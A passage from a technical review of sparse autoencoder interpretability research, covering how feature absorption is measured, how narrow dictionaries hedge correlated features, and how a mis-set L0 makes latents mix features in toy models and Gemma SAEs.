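Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total of all positive contributions from other latents. If $M$ falls short of the amount in the model's own activation, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$, the token's score is

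$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The score is 1 when the main latents do not activate and another latent supplies the direction. It is 0.78 in the toy example of partial absorption, where the child's latent supplied that fraction of the parent's direction. The ablation test would not count this case. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both.

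The revised measure can also overcount. Its definition allows for a minimum cosine and a minimum contribution, but the published settings effectively disable both, so any latent that happens to overlap with the probe counts towards $A$. Suppose the activation contains 10 units of the letter direction and the main latents supply 9. If unrelated latents add 3 units and subtract 2, the reconstruction is exact, yet the score is $3/(3+9) = 0.25$. Incidental overlaps should become more common as more latents fire, which would raise the score at high L0. The score instead falls as L0 rises, so overcounting is unlikely to explain that trend.

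Without the ablation, the measure also no longer shows that the model uses an absorbing latent's contribution to spell the word.

Papers that use *SAEBench* often report two measures, the mean absorption fraction and the full absorption rate. *AdaptiveK* (2025) defines the first by the formula above and the second as the share of tokens on which the main latents are inactive and one other latent dominates. The two measures can rank SAEs differently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports a mean fraction of 66.1% and a full rate of 17.0% for a public SAE trained on Mistral-7B, compared with a mean fraction of 25.3% and a full rate of 21.4% for the paper's own BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, which have 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120.

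*SAEBench* plots one minus the absorption score so that higher is better, and so does *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). Dalili and Mahdavi report absorption itself.

### Concepts other than spelling

Most published absorption figures come from the first-letter task, but spelling is a small and unusual part of what a language model represents. *Tree SAE* (2026) still used the task, and added the condition that a latent must reach an F1 above 0.4 to count as representing a letter. This is sensible, because a latent that never tracked the letter can't have gaps in tracking it.

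Dalili and Mahdavi extended the *SAEBench* measure to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used sentences from the Pile, a large text dataset, that naturally contain members of these families. Mean absorption in three kinds of standard SAE on GPT-2 Small ranged from 46.4% to 55.2%. The highest value, for BatchTopK, was about twice the figure on first letters.

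Absorption is therefore not confined to spelling, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. The result for TopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs. Families such as weekdays may also split into one latent per member, which leaves no arbitrary gap but could still raise the absorption score if the k-sparse probe doesn't select all of those latents. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some of these families occupy several dimensions in the model. If so, a single probe direction is a poor standard.

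### Absorption between concepts that merely overlap

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question whether absorption involves a child concept nested inside its parent. They represent each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and check which sets contain others. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma activations, they identified 7,067 latents that carried a letter's direction in place of the main latent on at least three test tokens. None of these latents fired only on tokens where the main latent also fired.

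That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an absorbing latent fires where the main latent doesn't. The more it absorbs, the smaller the share of its activating tokens that can also activate the main latent. Comparing the absorbing latents with the letter itself is more informative. About half of the tokens that activate them don't start with that letter.

One example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. The main latent for "starts with S" misses 682 test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Latent 2108 fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the 4,379 tokens it fires on start with S. The tokens that start with S and the tokens that contain "st" are therefore overlapping sets, and neither is a subset of the other.

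In the toy model, absorption persisted when the parent was present for 95% of the child's firings, which is far more than 56%. But the overlap that matters in training may be larger than 56%, because the count treats all tokens in the vocabulary equally, while common tokens have more influence on training. The main latents also fire on more tokens than their labels describe. In 55% of the cases that Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined, the latent assigned to a letter fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place. Such a latent represents something like "S near the start", so a token such as "estanding" belongs to both concepts.

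Latent 2108 has a cosine of 0.476 with the letter direction, compared with 0.12 for the "short" latent. It could reasonably count as a second main latent for S, in which case its 306 tokens would be feature splitting. Whether it does depends on the F1 threshold of 0.03 in the k-sparse probing step.

A count of missed tokens can't replace the absorption test. Across the 36 SAEs in the same experiments, only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's latent were absorbed. Some SAEs with a low L0 had no latent for the letter. In other cases, the model encoded the letter weakly. For example, the main latent for M missed 243 Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly, but only six of these were absorbed. Absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the misses in TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80. It was also spread across many latents. At 65,000 latents and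 an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, so repairing one would restore only a small part of the main latent's coverage.

### Encoder-decoder asymmetry as a sign without labels

All of these tests need a labelled concept, so they leave most of a dictionary unchecked. Chanin and colleagues suggest a possible alternative, which is to compute the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions from the SAE's weights alone. In the toy model, absorption makes these directions differ. With one parent and one fully absorbed child, the cosine is about 0.71 for both latents, compared with 1 for latents without absorption.

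They also warn that the encoder and decoder directions may differ for other reasons, and superposition is an obvious one. If two independent features have directions with a cosine of $c$, an encoder that detects one and ignores the other must point partly away from the second feature. Its cosine with the correct decoder direction is then $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 0.87 when $c = 0.5$, even without absorption.

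The check can also miss real absorption. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, so if its encoder lacked the S direction and otherwise matched its decoder, the cosine between the two would still be 0.993. The parent's encoder may be more revealing because it has to exclude every child that absorbs it, but the exclusion is hard to trace to any one child. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the encoder directions of parent and child latents were nearly perpendicular, whereas the toy model with one child gives a cosine of −0.71. The number of children may explain the difference. If 79 children suppress a parent equally, the same arithmetic gives a cosine of about −0.11 with each.

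A low cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can thus help pick out latents whose missed tokens are worth examining, but a high one doesn't rule out absorption.

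## Choosing the width and how too few latents mix correlated features

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, but *Feature Hedging* describes a problem with narrow dictionaries. When an SAE has no latent for a feature, part of that feature's direction ends up in the latents of correlated features.

### Two features and a single latent

Chanin and colleagues started with the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent. They trained it on activations made from two perpendicular features of strength 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature $\mathbf{f}_1$ fired on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often $\mathbf{f}_2$ fired with and without it:

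| Relation | Chance of $\mathbf{f}_2$ when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present | Chance of $\mathbf{f}_2$ when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is absent | Direction of the trained latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | $\mathbf{f}_1$ plus about a quarter as much $\mathbf{f}_2$ | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | $\mathbf{f}_1$ plus some $\mathbf{f}_2$ | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
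| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | $\mathbf{f}_1$ minus some $\mathbf{f}_2$ | No |

The signs follow from minimizing squared error. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present. The SAE can't detect $\mathbf{f}_2$, so it can only add one fixed amount of it when the latent fires and another when it doesn't. The best amount in each case is the average, which is the chance that $\mathbf{f}_2$ is present in that case. When the latent doesn't fire, only the decoder offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ (also called the decoder bias) can supply this amount. When the latent fires, its decoder direction has to supply the difference between the two chances. That difference is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the negative one.

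The same calculation shows why even independent features appear in the decoder offset. In that experiment, the latent matched $\mathbf{f}_1$ exactly, but the offset contained $\mathbf{f}_2$ at a strength of 0.2, the rate at which $\mathbf{f}_2$ fired. This offset causes a squared error of 0.04 on the 80% of inputs without $\mathbf{f}_2$ but lowers the error from 1 to 0.64 on the other 20%, so the average falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues describe the offset as tracking a feature that is always on, which makes every other feature its child.

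The L1 penalty helps only when mixing makes the latent fire on more inputs. Under positive correlation, $\mathbf{f}_2$ appears without $\mathbf{f}_1$ on 7.5% of inputs, and a latent whose encoder includes some $\mathbf{f}_2$ may fire on those. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001 the latent was a mixture, and with 0.1 it was $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone. In the hierarchy, $\mathbf{f}_2$ never appears without $\mathbf{f}_1$, so including it adds no firings, and neither does a negative component.

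Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE a second latent and kept the weak penalty. The SAE recovered both features exactly, whether their correlation was positive or negative, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing. But a second latent leads to absorption for the hierarchical pair.

### Why squared error favours the mixture

The best single latent for hierarchical features can be calculated exactly. Chanin and colleagues considered a tied SAE without offsets and with only one latent, which uses the same unit direction $\mathbf{l}$ to encode and decode. They plotted its loss as $\mathbf{l}$ rotated from the parent $\mathbf{f}_1$ towards the child $\mathbf{f}_2$. In one case, $\mathbf{f}_1$ appears alone on 30% of inputs, both features appear on 10%, and neither appears on the remaining 60%.

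The reconstruction of an input $\mathbf{x}$ is $(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{l}$, so the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \mathbf{l}^\top \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{l}, \qquad \mathbf{M} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows and columns of $\mathbf{M}$, the second-moment matrix, stand for $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$. The diagonal entries are the rates at which the features fire, and the off-diagonal entry is the rate at which they fire together. The first term of the error is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$, whatever the latent. The error is therefore lowest when $\mathbf{l}$ is the eigenvector of $\mathbf{M}$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is about 0.430:

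$$\mathbf{l} \approx 0.96\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.29\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

This latent has an average error of about 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that points exactly along $\mathbf{f}_1$:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone | Error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 30% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

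The mixture reconstructs the common input imperfectly, but it captures part of the child on the rarer input, where the pure latent misses the child completely. This gives the mixture a lower squared loss, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If the loss were the plain length of the error, the pure latent would do better, with a loss of 0.100 against 0.154 for the mixture. In an earlier post about the same work, Chanin and colleagues found that this unsquared loss was lowest for the pure parent latent when the parent appeared alone on 35% of inputs and with the child on 20%, but not when the child was present on most of the parent's inputs.

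More generally, the angle $\theta$ between the best latent and the parent satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P_{\text{both}}}{P_{\text{alone}}}$$

which is zero only if the child never fires. The earlier post gives an equivalent quadratic equation. If the parent appears alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the latent becomes $0.76\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.65\,\mathbf{f}_2$, close to an equal mixture. An L1 penalty hardly matters. A coefficient of 0.1 turns the latent in the first example by less than a fifth of a degree, and it turns it further from the parent.

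The SAEs in Plascencia's experiments ended up far from the dictionaries that theory predicted, which is a reason to check this calculation against a trained SAE. With the firing rates of the hierarchical experiment above (20% parent alone, 5% both), the formula gives a latent with 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and the trained latent had about a quarter as much.

The same effect appears in larger toy models with many features. In the earlier post, Chanin and colleagues used 20 features with random correlations and an SAE with five latents. Five features fired on about 25% of inputs and were uncorrelated with each other, and the rest fired on about 10%. The latents mainly tracked the five frequent features, but each also contained components of other features. These components were much larger when the less frequent features fired on 15% of inputs instead of 10%.

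An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features even when its L0 is set correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on 50 correlated features, each less frequent than the one before. They set the target L0 to 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were active at once. The latents mixed features less at this L0 than at a much higher or lower one, but they still contained components of the 25 features that had no latent.

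### Measuring hedging in language models

Hedging requires that some features lack latents and that these missing features are correlated with features that have them. Chanin and colleagues consider both conditions almost certain in SAEs trained on language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that gives separate evidence of missing features. Copying latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one cut the smaller one's squared error by about 10% when the copied latents resembled none of its own.

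Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in how a dictionary changes as it grows. If a latent contains part of a missing feature and a new latent then takes over that feature, the old latent should lose that part, so its decoder direction should move along the direction of the new latent.

The earlier post describes an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that began with 64 latents and gained 64 at a time, up to 512. Every width was trained for a total of 600 million tokens. About 40% to 50% of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a space spanned by 64 random directions. The share fell as the SAE grew.

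*Feature Hedging* turns this test into a score called hedging degree:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents. Chanin and colleagues used 250 million tokens.
2. Make a second version with 64 extra latents, each starting from a random direction.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens, so that the extra latents are the only planned difference between them.
4. Scale all decoder directions to length one. For each original latent $i$, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended SAE from the one in the extended SAE. Call the difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$.
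5. Measure the length of the part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions.
6. Subtract the length of the part that lies in a space spanned by 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

In symbols, if $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ are the projections onto the two spaces,

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\Big)$$

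The random baseline matters because a change in an arbitrary direction already has about a sixth of its length in any 64 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. If $h$ is above zero, the old latents moved along the new ones more than chance would explain.

The score uses only decoder directions in order to exclude absorption, which leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged. Feature splitting is harder to exclude. If an "L" latent becomes a lowercase "l" latent when a new latent starts firing on the uppercase tokens, the original latent's decoder moves away from the uppercase direction, which would also raise $h$.

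### Width matters more than layer or L0

Chanin and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and checked the results on layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging degree dropped a lot as width increased. It was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE, even at 65,536 latents.

The layer made no large difference. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. The two types also differed in sparsity, with an L0 of 25 for BatchTopK and around 50 for L1 at the standard settings.

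The decline in hedging degree with width is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half and a dictionary of 65,536 by a tenth of a percent. The features that a wide SAE still lacks are probably rare, and any 64 of them may be correlated with only a few of its latents. The existing latents would then move little on average, even if thousands of other missing features still contributed to the mixing. Chanin and colleagues found that at a width of 8,192 the score kept rising until they added about 250 latents, so adding only 64 gives a lower score than adding more would. Hedging degree is useful for comparing SAEs with the same number of added latents, but it doesn't measure the total mixing in a dictionary.

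It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training two further SAEs from the one under test. The earlier post explored a sign that takes less compute to check, the length of the decoder offset. The offset should shrink as features that it partly represents get latents of their own. In the growing SAE it shrank at first, but began to lengthen again between 2,000 and 4,000 latents. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, it generally shrank as the width increased from 16,000 latents to a million, but it was also much shorter at low L0. Chanin and colleagues had only a tentative explanation for the lengthening in the growing SAE and none for the effect of L0, so the offset isn't a usable test.

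### Whether hedging degree can detect mixing caused by L0

Chanin and colleagues also varied L0 from about 5 to 200 at a width of 8,192. Very low values seemed to raise hedging degree in BatchTopK SAEs, but width had a much larger effect. One might conclude that L0 hardly affects mixing.

The measure can't support that conclusion, because it adds latents without letting more of them fire. A BatchTopK SAE limited to 25 active latents per input has the same limit after the extension. If its latents mix features because that limit is too low, adding latents doesn't help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who call mixing at low L0 a version of hedging, produced it in toy models in which the SAE already had a latent for every feature, so there was no missing feature for a new latent to take over from the old ones.

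*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* likewise treats both shortages as cases of an SAE without enough resources to reconstruct its input. The reconstruction loss may well cause both problems, but a test that relieves one shortage doesn't measure the effect of the other. The small rise at very low L0 could even be indirect, because if the new latents mix the same features as the old ones, their directions will overlap with any change in the old ones.

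A further complication is that the L1 SAEs with the lowest L0 went through a different procedure from the others. At high penalties, most of the added latents would have died, so Chanin and colleagues temporarily lowered the penalty after adding them.

### Adding one latent to a trained SAE

Hedging degree is an average over thousands of latents, so Chanin and colleagues also looked at a single case. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then continued training two versions, one with an added latent and one without. After training, the new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance.

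They then found that, of the old latents, latent 3094 had lost the most of the new latent's direction. Latent 3094 fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that states what kind of file a page is linking to. Most links that use "rel" are to CSS files, but some are to icons or other resources. Before the extension, the "rel" latent apparently included part of the CSS direction, much as the single latent in the toy model included part of the child feature's direction.

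The example fits hedging well because nothing in the procedure favoured a latent related to CSS. But it is only one added latent, and its link with latent 3094 is inferred from reading the text on which each fires. Shi and colleagues make the more general point that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target. If Gemma itself represents "rel" and CSS links partly as one thing, the original latent may have described the model correctly. Determining whether it did would require evidence about how Gemma uses these directions, which a change in the SAE's decoder can't provide.

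### Absorption and hedging pull width in opposite directions

Absorption and hedging can both start from the same pair of features, and the number of latents helps determine which one occurs:

| | Absorption | Hedging from too few latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents available | Both features have one | One feature has none |
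| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder | Differ | Change about equally |
| Required relation between features | A hierarchy, or close to one | Any correlation, positive or negative |

For the parent and child in the 30% and 10% example, a dictionary with one latent contains $0.96\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.29\,\mathbf{f}_2$. With two latents and a sparsity penalty, the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. Widening the SAE therefore replaces hedging with absorption, and neither dictionary has a clean latent for each feature.

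In a real SAE, absorption and hedging can occur at once in different parts of the dictionary. At 65,536 latents, some features have enough specific latents to cause absorption, while others still have none, judging by the hedging score. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own, but those groups hedge as narrow SAEs do.

The measurements suggest that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B needs more than 4,096 latents. Hedging degree was highest at that width and below, so the reduction in absorption is probably not worth the extra hedging. The measurements don't identify a best width above 4,096. Absorption kept rising up to a million latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, but the hedging results stop at 65,536. The two scores also have no common scale, because the absorption score measures how latents fire on first letters and hedging degree measures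 how far decoder directions move.

Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores don't measure whether latents mix correlated features, so they aren't enough to choose a width. Shi and colleagues report that in *SAEBench*, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every training method. It also improved automated interpretability, which tests how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. But in another experiment they cite, dictionaries with frozen random directions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, close to the 0.90 of trained ones.

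The choice therefore depends partly on what the latents are for. Absorption is the bigger problem when detecting every case of a broad concept, because the latent may not activate on some of them. For steering a model by adding a latent's decoder direction, hedging matters more. In the example above, adding one unit of the parent would also add 0.30 units of the child, including in contexts where the child doesn't belong.

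## What happens when L0 is set too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso isolated the effect of L0 by training BatchTopK SAEs with as many latents as the toy model had features, so a shortage of latents could not cause any mixing.

### A small shortfall with five features

Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features that each fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of either 0.4 or −0.4 with each of the other four. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and then trained it with an L0 of 1.8.

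Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, with the same sign as the correlation. In further runs at the same L0, the amount of mixing changed with the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, and there was no mixing at zero correlation.

Mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features so little that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could no longer measure the mixing. The same pattern appeared when the features overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, although the researchers had to use an L0 of 1.9 there because 1.8 did too much damage.

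The signs match those of the single-latent SAEs in the previous section, probably for a similar reason. If the latent for feature 0 often can't fire, the decoder offset can supply an average amount of feature 0, and the latents that do fire can correct that amount up or down.

Setting L0 15% too low therefore made the dictionary nearly unrecognisable, and nobody knows the true L0 of a language model to within 15%. But features that fire on 40% of inputs are unusually frequent, so the tolerance for error in a real model could be quite different.

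### Fifty features at three settings

A larger toy model had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations between features. The most frequent feature fired on 34.5% of inputs and the least frequent on 5%. Feature strengths varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although the firing rates they state add up to about 9.9.

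| L0 in training | Resulting dictionary |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for frequent features are the worst |
| 11 | Each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many still match one |

The dictionary got worse the further L0 was from the true value of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, but the SAE with an L0 of 5 had none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that setting L0 too low is perhaps even worse than setting it too high. The comparison is slightly uneven, because 5 is less than half the true value and 18 is less than twice it.

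### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

Training at an L0 of 5 didn't produce the correct dictionary, apparently because an incorrect one gives lower reconstruction error at that L0. When the SAE that had learned the correct dictionary at an L0 of 11 was allowed only five active latents, its squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at 5.

An error of 4.88 is about what one would expect. An average input has 11 active features, so five latents that each represent one feature must leave out six. Each omission adds the square of that feature's strength to the error. BatchTopK leaves out the weakest features, and with strengths distributed as above, the weakest six elevenths have an average square of about 0.80, so leaving out six gives an error of about 4.8.

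Mixed latents recover part of what the correct dictionary leaves out, as the single latent did for a parent and child in the previous section. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't prevent this mixing, because the correct dictionary has a higher loss than the mixed one.

### What this does to plots of reconstruction against sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE directly from the true features, varied its L0 while keeping its dictionary fixed, and added the resulting curve to the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity. Below the true L0, the trained SAEs reconstructed the input better than this correct SAE. With a single active latent, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance, even though its latents bore almost no relation to the true features. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, says that a paper on SAE architectures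 would have concluded from this plot that the correct SAE was worse.

When training methods are compared at the same L0 and that L0 is too low, one method may have a lower error either because it recovers features better or because it mixes them more effectively. Plots of error against L0 can't distinguish these cases, so they are weak evidence for the published rankings based on them, though those rankings may still be right.

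Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a similar mismatch in a much larger synthetic model. The model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features, and a true L0 of 34. They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed their inputs poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly on both measures.

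Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance when the features were packed into fewer dimensions, but they matched the features less closely. They apparently reduced the error by fitting the interference between overlapping features. The tests covered L0 values above and below 34, so good reconstruction can be misleading even when L0 isn't too low.

### A proof for two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a low L0 favours mixing (Theorem F.1). They consider two perpendicular features of length one, $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$. The first fires alone with probability $P_1$, the second alone with probability $P_2$, and both together with probability $P_{12}$. The SAE has two latents and no offsets, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and can activate only one latent per input. If more than one feature is active on average, the SAE with the lowest expected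 squared error mixes the two features.

The proof fixes the second latent at $\mathbf{f}_2$ and tilts the first one towards it. The first latent then points along $\alpha\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{f}_2$, scaled to length one, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The correct latent has $\alpha = 1$. An input with only $\mathbf{f}_2$ activates the second latent and causes no error. If both features have a strength of 1 and the first latent fires when they occur together, the expected error is

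$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from adding some $\mathbf{f}_2$ when $\mathbf{f}_1$ fires alone. The second is the error on inputs where both features fire, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$.

In their worked example, $P_1$ and $P_{12}$ are both 0.4 and $\mathbf{f}_2$ never fires alone. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.40, because it misses one of the two features whenever both are present. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the error is 0.154. Minimising the formula gives an error of about 0.153 at $\alpha \approx 0.62$, where the first latent is $0.85\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.53\,\mathbf{f}_2$.

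With that mixture, the second latent never fires, because $\mathbf{f}_2$ never appears by itself, and when both features are present, the first latent has an activation of 1.38 and the second has an activation of 1. The SAE effectively has one latent, so the mixture matches the formula for a single-latent SAE in the previous section.

### How the mixture becomes absorption

The proof keeps the second latent at $\mathbf{f}_2$, but training can move both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't work out that case. It is a short calculation, and in their example the error can then fall to zero:

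| Dictionary | First latent | Second latent | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | 0.40 |
| Best with the second latent fixed | $0.85\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.53\,\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | 0.153 |
| Best with both free | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |

In the last dictionary, an input with $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone gives activations of 1 and 0.71, so the first latent fires. An input with both features gives 1 and 1.41, so the second fires. In both cases, the latent that fires reconstructs the input exactly.

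This is the absorbed solution, with $\mathbf{f}_1$ as the parent and $\mathbf{f}_2$ as the child. The theorem's conclusion still holds because one latent mixes the two features, but the best dictionary for this example absorbs the parent rather than hedging.

If $\mathbf{f}_2$ sometimes fires alone, with $P_1 = 0.4$ and $P_2 = P_{12} = 0.2$, the same calculation gives a best dictionary whose first latent is $\mathbf{f}_1$ and whose second is $0.53\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.85\,\mathbf{f}_2$. Its error is about 0.076, compared with 0.20 for the correct dictionary. The second latent contains less of $\mathbf{f}_1$ than before because that component is wrong whenever $\mathbf{f}_2$ fires alone, and it shrinks further as $\mathbf{f}_2$ fires alone more often.

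Absorption and the mixing of merely correlated features are therefore closely related when the number of active latents is limited. In this two-feature case, the change from one to the other is gradual and depends on how often the second feature appears without the first. In the narrow SAEs of Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, adding a second latent removed the mixing unless the features were hierarchical.

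The example also shows a limit of using encoder-decoder asymmetry to detect absorption. The encoder and decoder directions are identical here by construction, yet the parent's latent still fails to fire when the child's latent takes the only available slot. In a TopK SAE, competition for slots can keep a latent from firing even if its encoder contains no component of the child feature.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* relates the errors differently. In its idealised model, the sparse-reconstruction objective itself rewards merging features, while absorption arises because the directions selected first change what is left for later ones to reconstruct. In the two-feature calculation, absorption doesn't depend on this order, because the absorbed dictionary has the lowest error. The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering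 its firing pattern, and shows that neither guarantees the other. For example, a parent latent under absorption has the right decoder direction but the wrong firing pattern.

### More than two features

Theorem F.2 covers any number of perpendicular features, again with one latent for each, tied weights and no offsets. The SAE uses TopK, so at most $K$ latents fire on each input. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ isn't among the top $K$. By the theorem, the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the expected error, so a small change to the dictionary can reduce the error.

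The proof adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $\mathbf{f}_j$ to latent $i$ and rescales the latent to length one. If the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the error within the plane they span on those inputs is

$$\frac{(\varepsilon m_i - m_j)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which initially falls at a rate of $2 m_i m_j$ as $\varepsilon$ increases. On other inputs, the change costs at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. The argument applies to every such pair of features, which fits the finding that an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

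The theorem's condition applies to single inputs, however, and the true L0 is an average over inputs. If some inputs have more active features than average, a TopK SAE with $K$ equal to the true L0 still meets the condition. The theorem therefore implies that the correct dictionary is unstable in a TopK SAE even at the true L0, and that $K$ would have to match the largest number of features active on any input to avoid this. BatchTopK can give more latents to inputs with more features, which may be why it recovered all 50 features at an L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK as well, but they didn't test TopK separately.

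The theorem also doesn't explain the sign of the mixing. Strengths are always positive, so under the proof, adding a positive amount of $\mathbf{f}_j$ is better whether the features are correlated, independent or anti-correlated. In the five-feature experiments, however, independent features didn't mix and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. The difference probably comes from the decoder offset, which the theorem excludes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that anti-correlation reverses the direction, but the evidence that mixing follows the sign of the correlation comes from the experiments, not the proof.

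### Too many active latents

Above the true L0, the correct dictionary can reconstruct every input in these toy models, but so can some incorrect ones. Consider two perpendicular features and a dictionary with the directions $\mathbf{f}_1 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ (leaving out the scaling to length one). An input with $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone is the first direction plus 0.3 times the second:

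$$(\mathbf{f}_1 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2) + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2 = \mathbf{f}_1$$

The reconstruction is exact, but it takes two active latents instead of one. At the true L0, these extra activations would exceed the limit and cause errors elsewhere. With a higher L0 they fit, and the reconstruction loss is the same for both dictionaries. Factors such as the starting weights then determine which dictionary training reaches.

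This helps explain why the damage was less uniform at an L0 of 18 than at 5. Training pushes the SAE away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low, but when L0 is too high, it only stops pushing the SAE toward that dictionary, so latents that happen to learn their correct feature can keep it.

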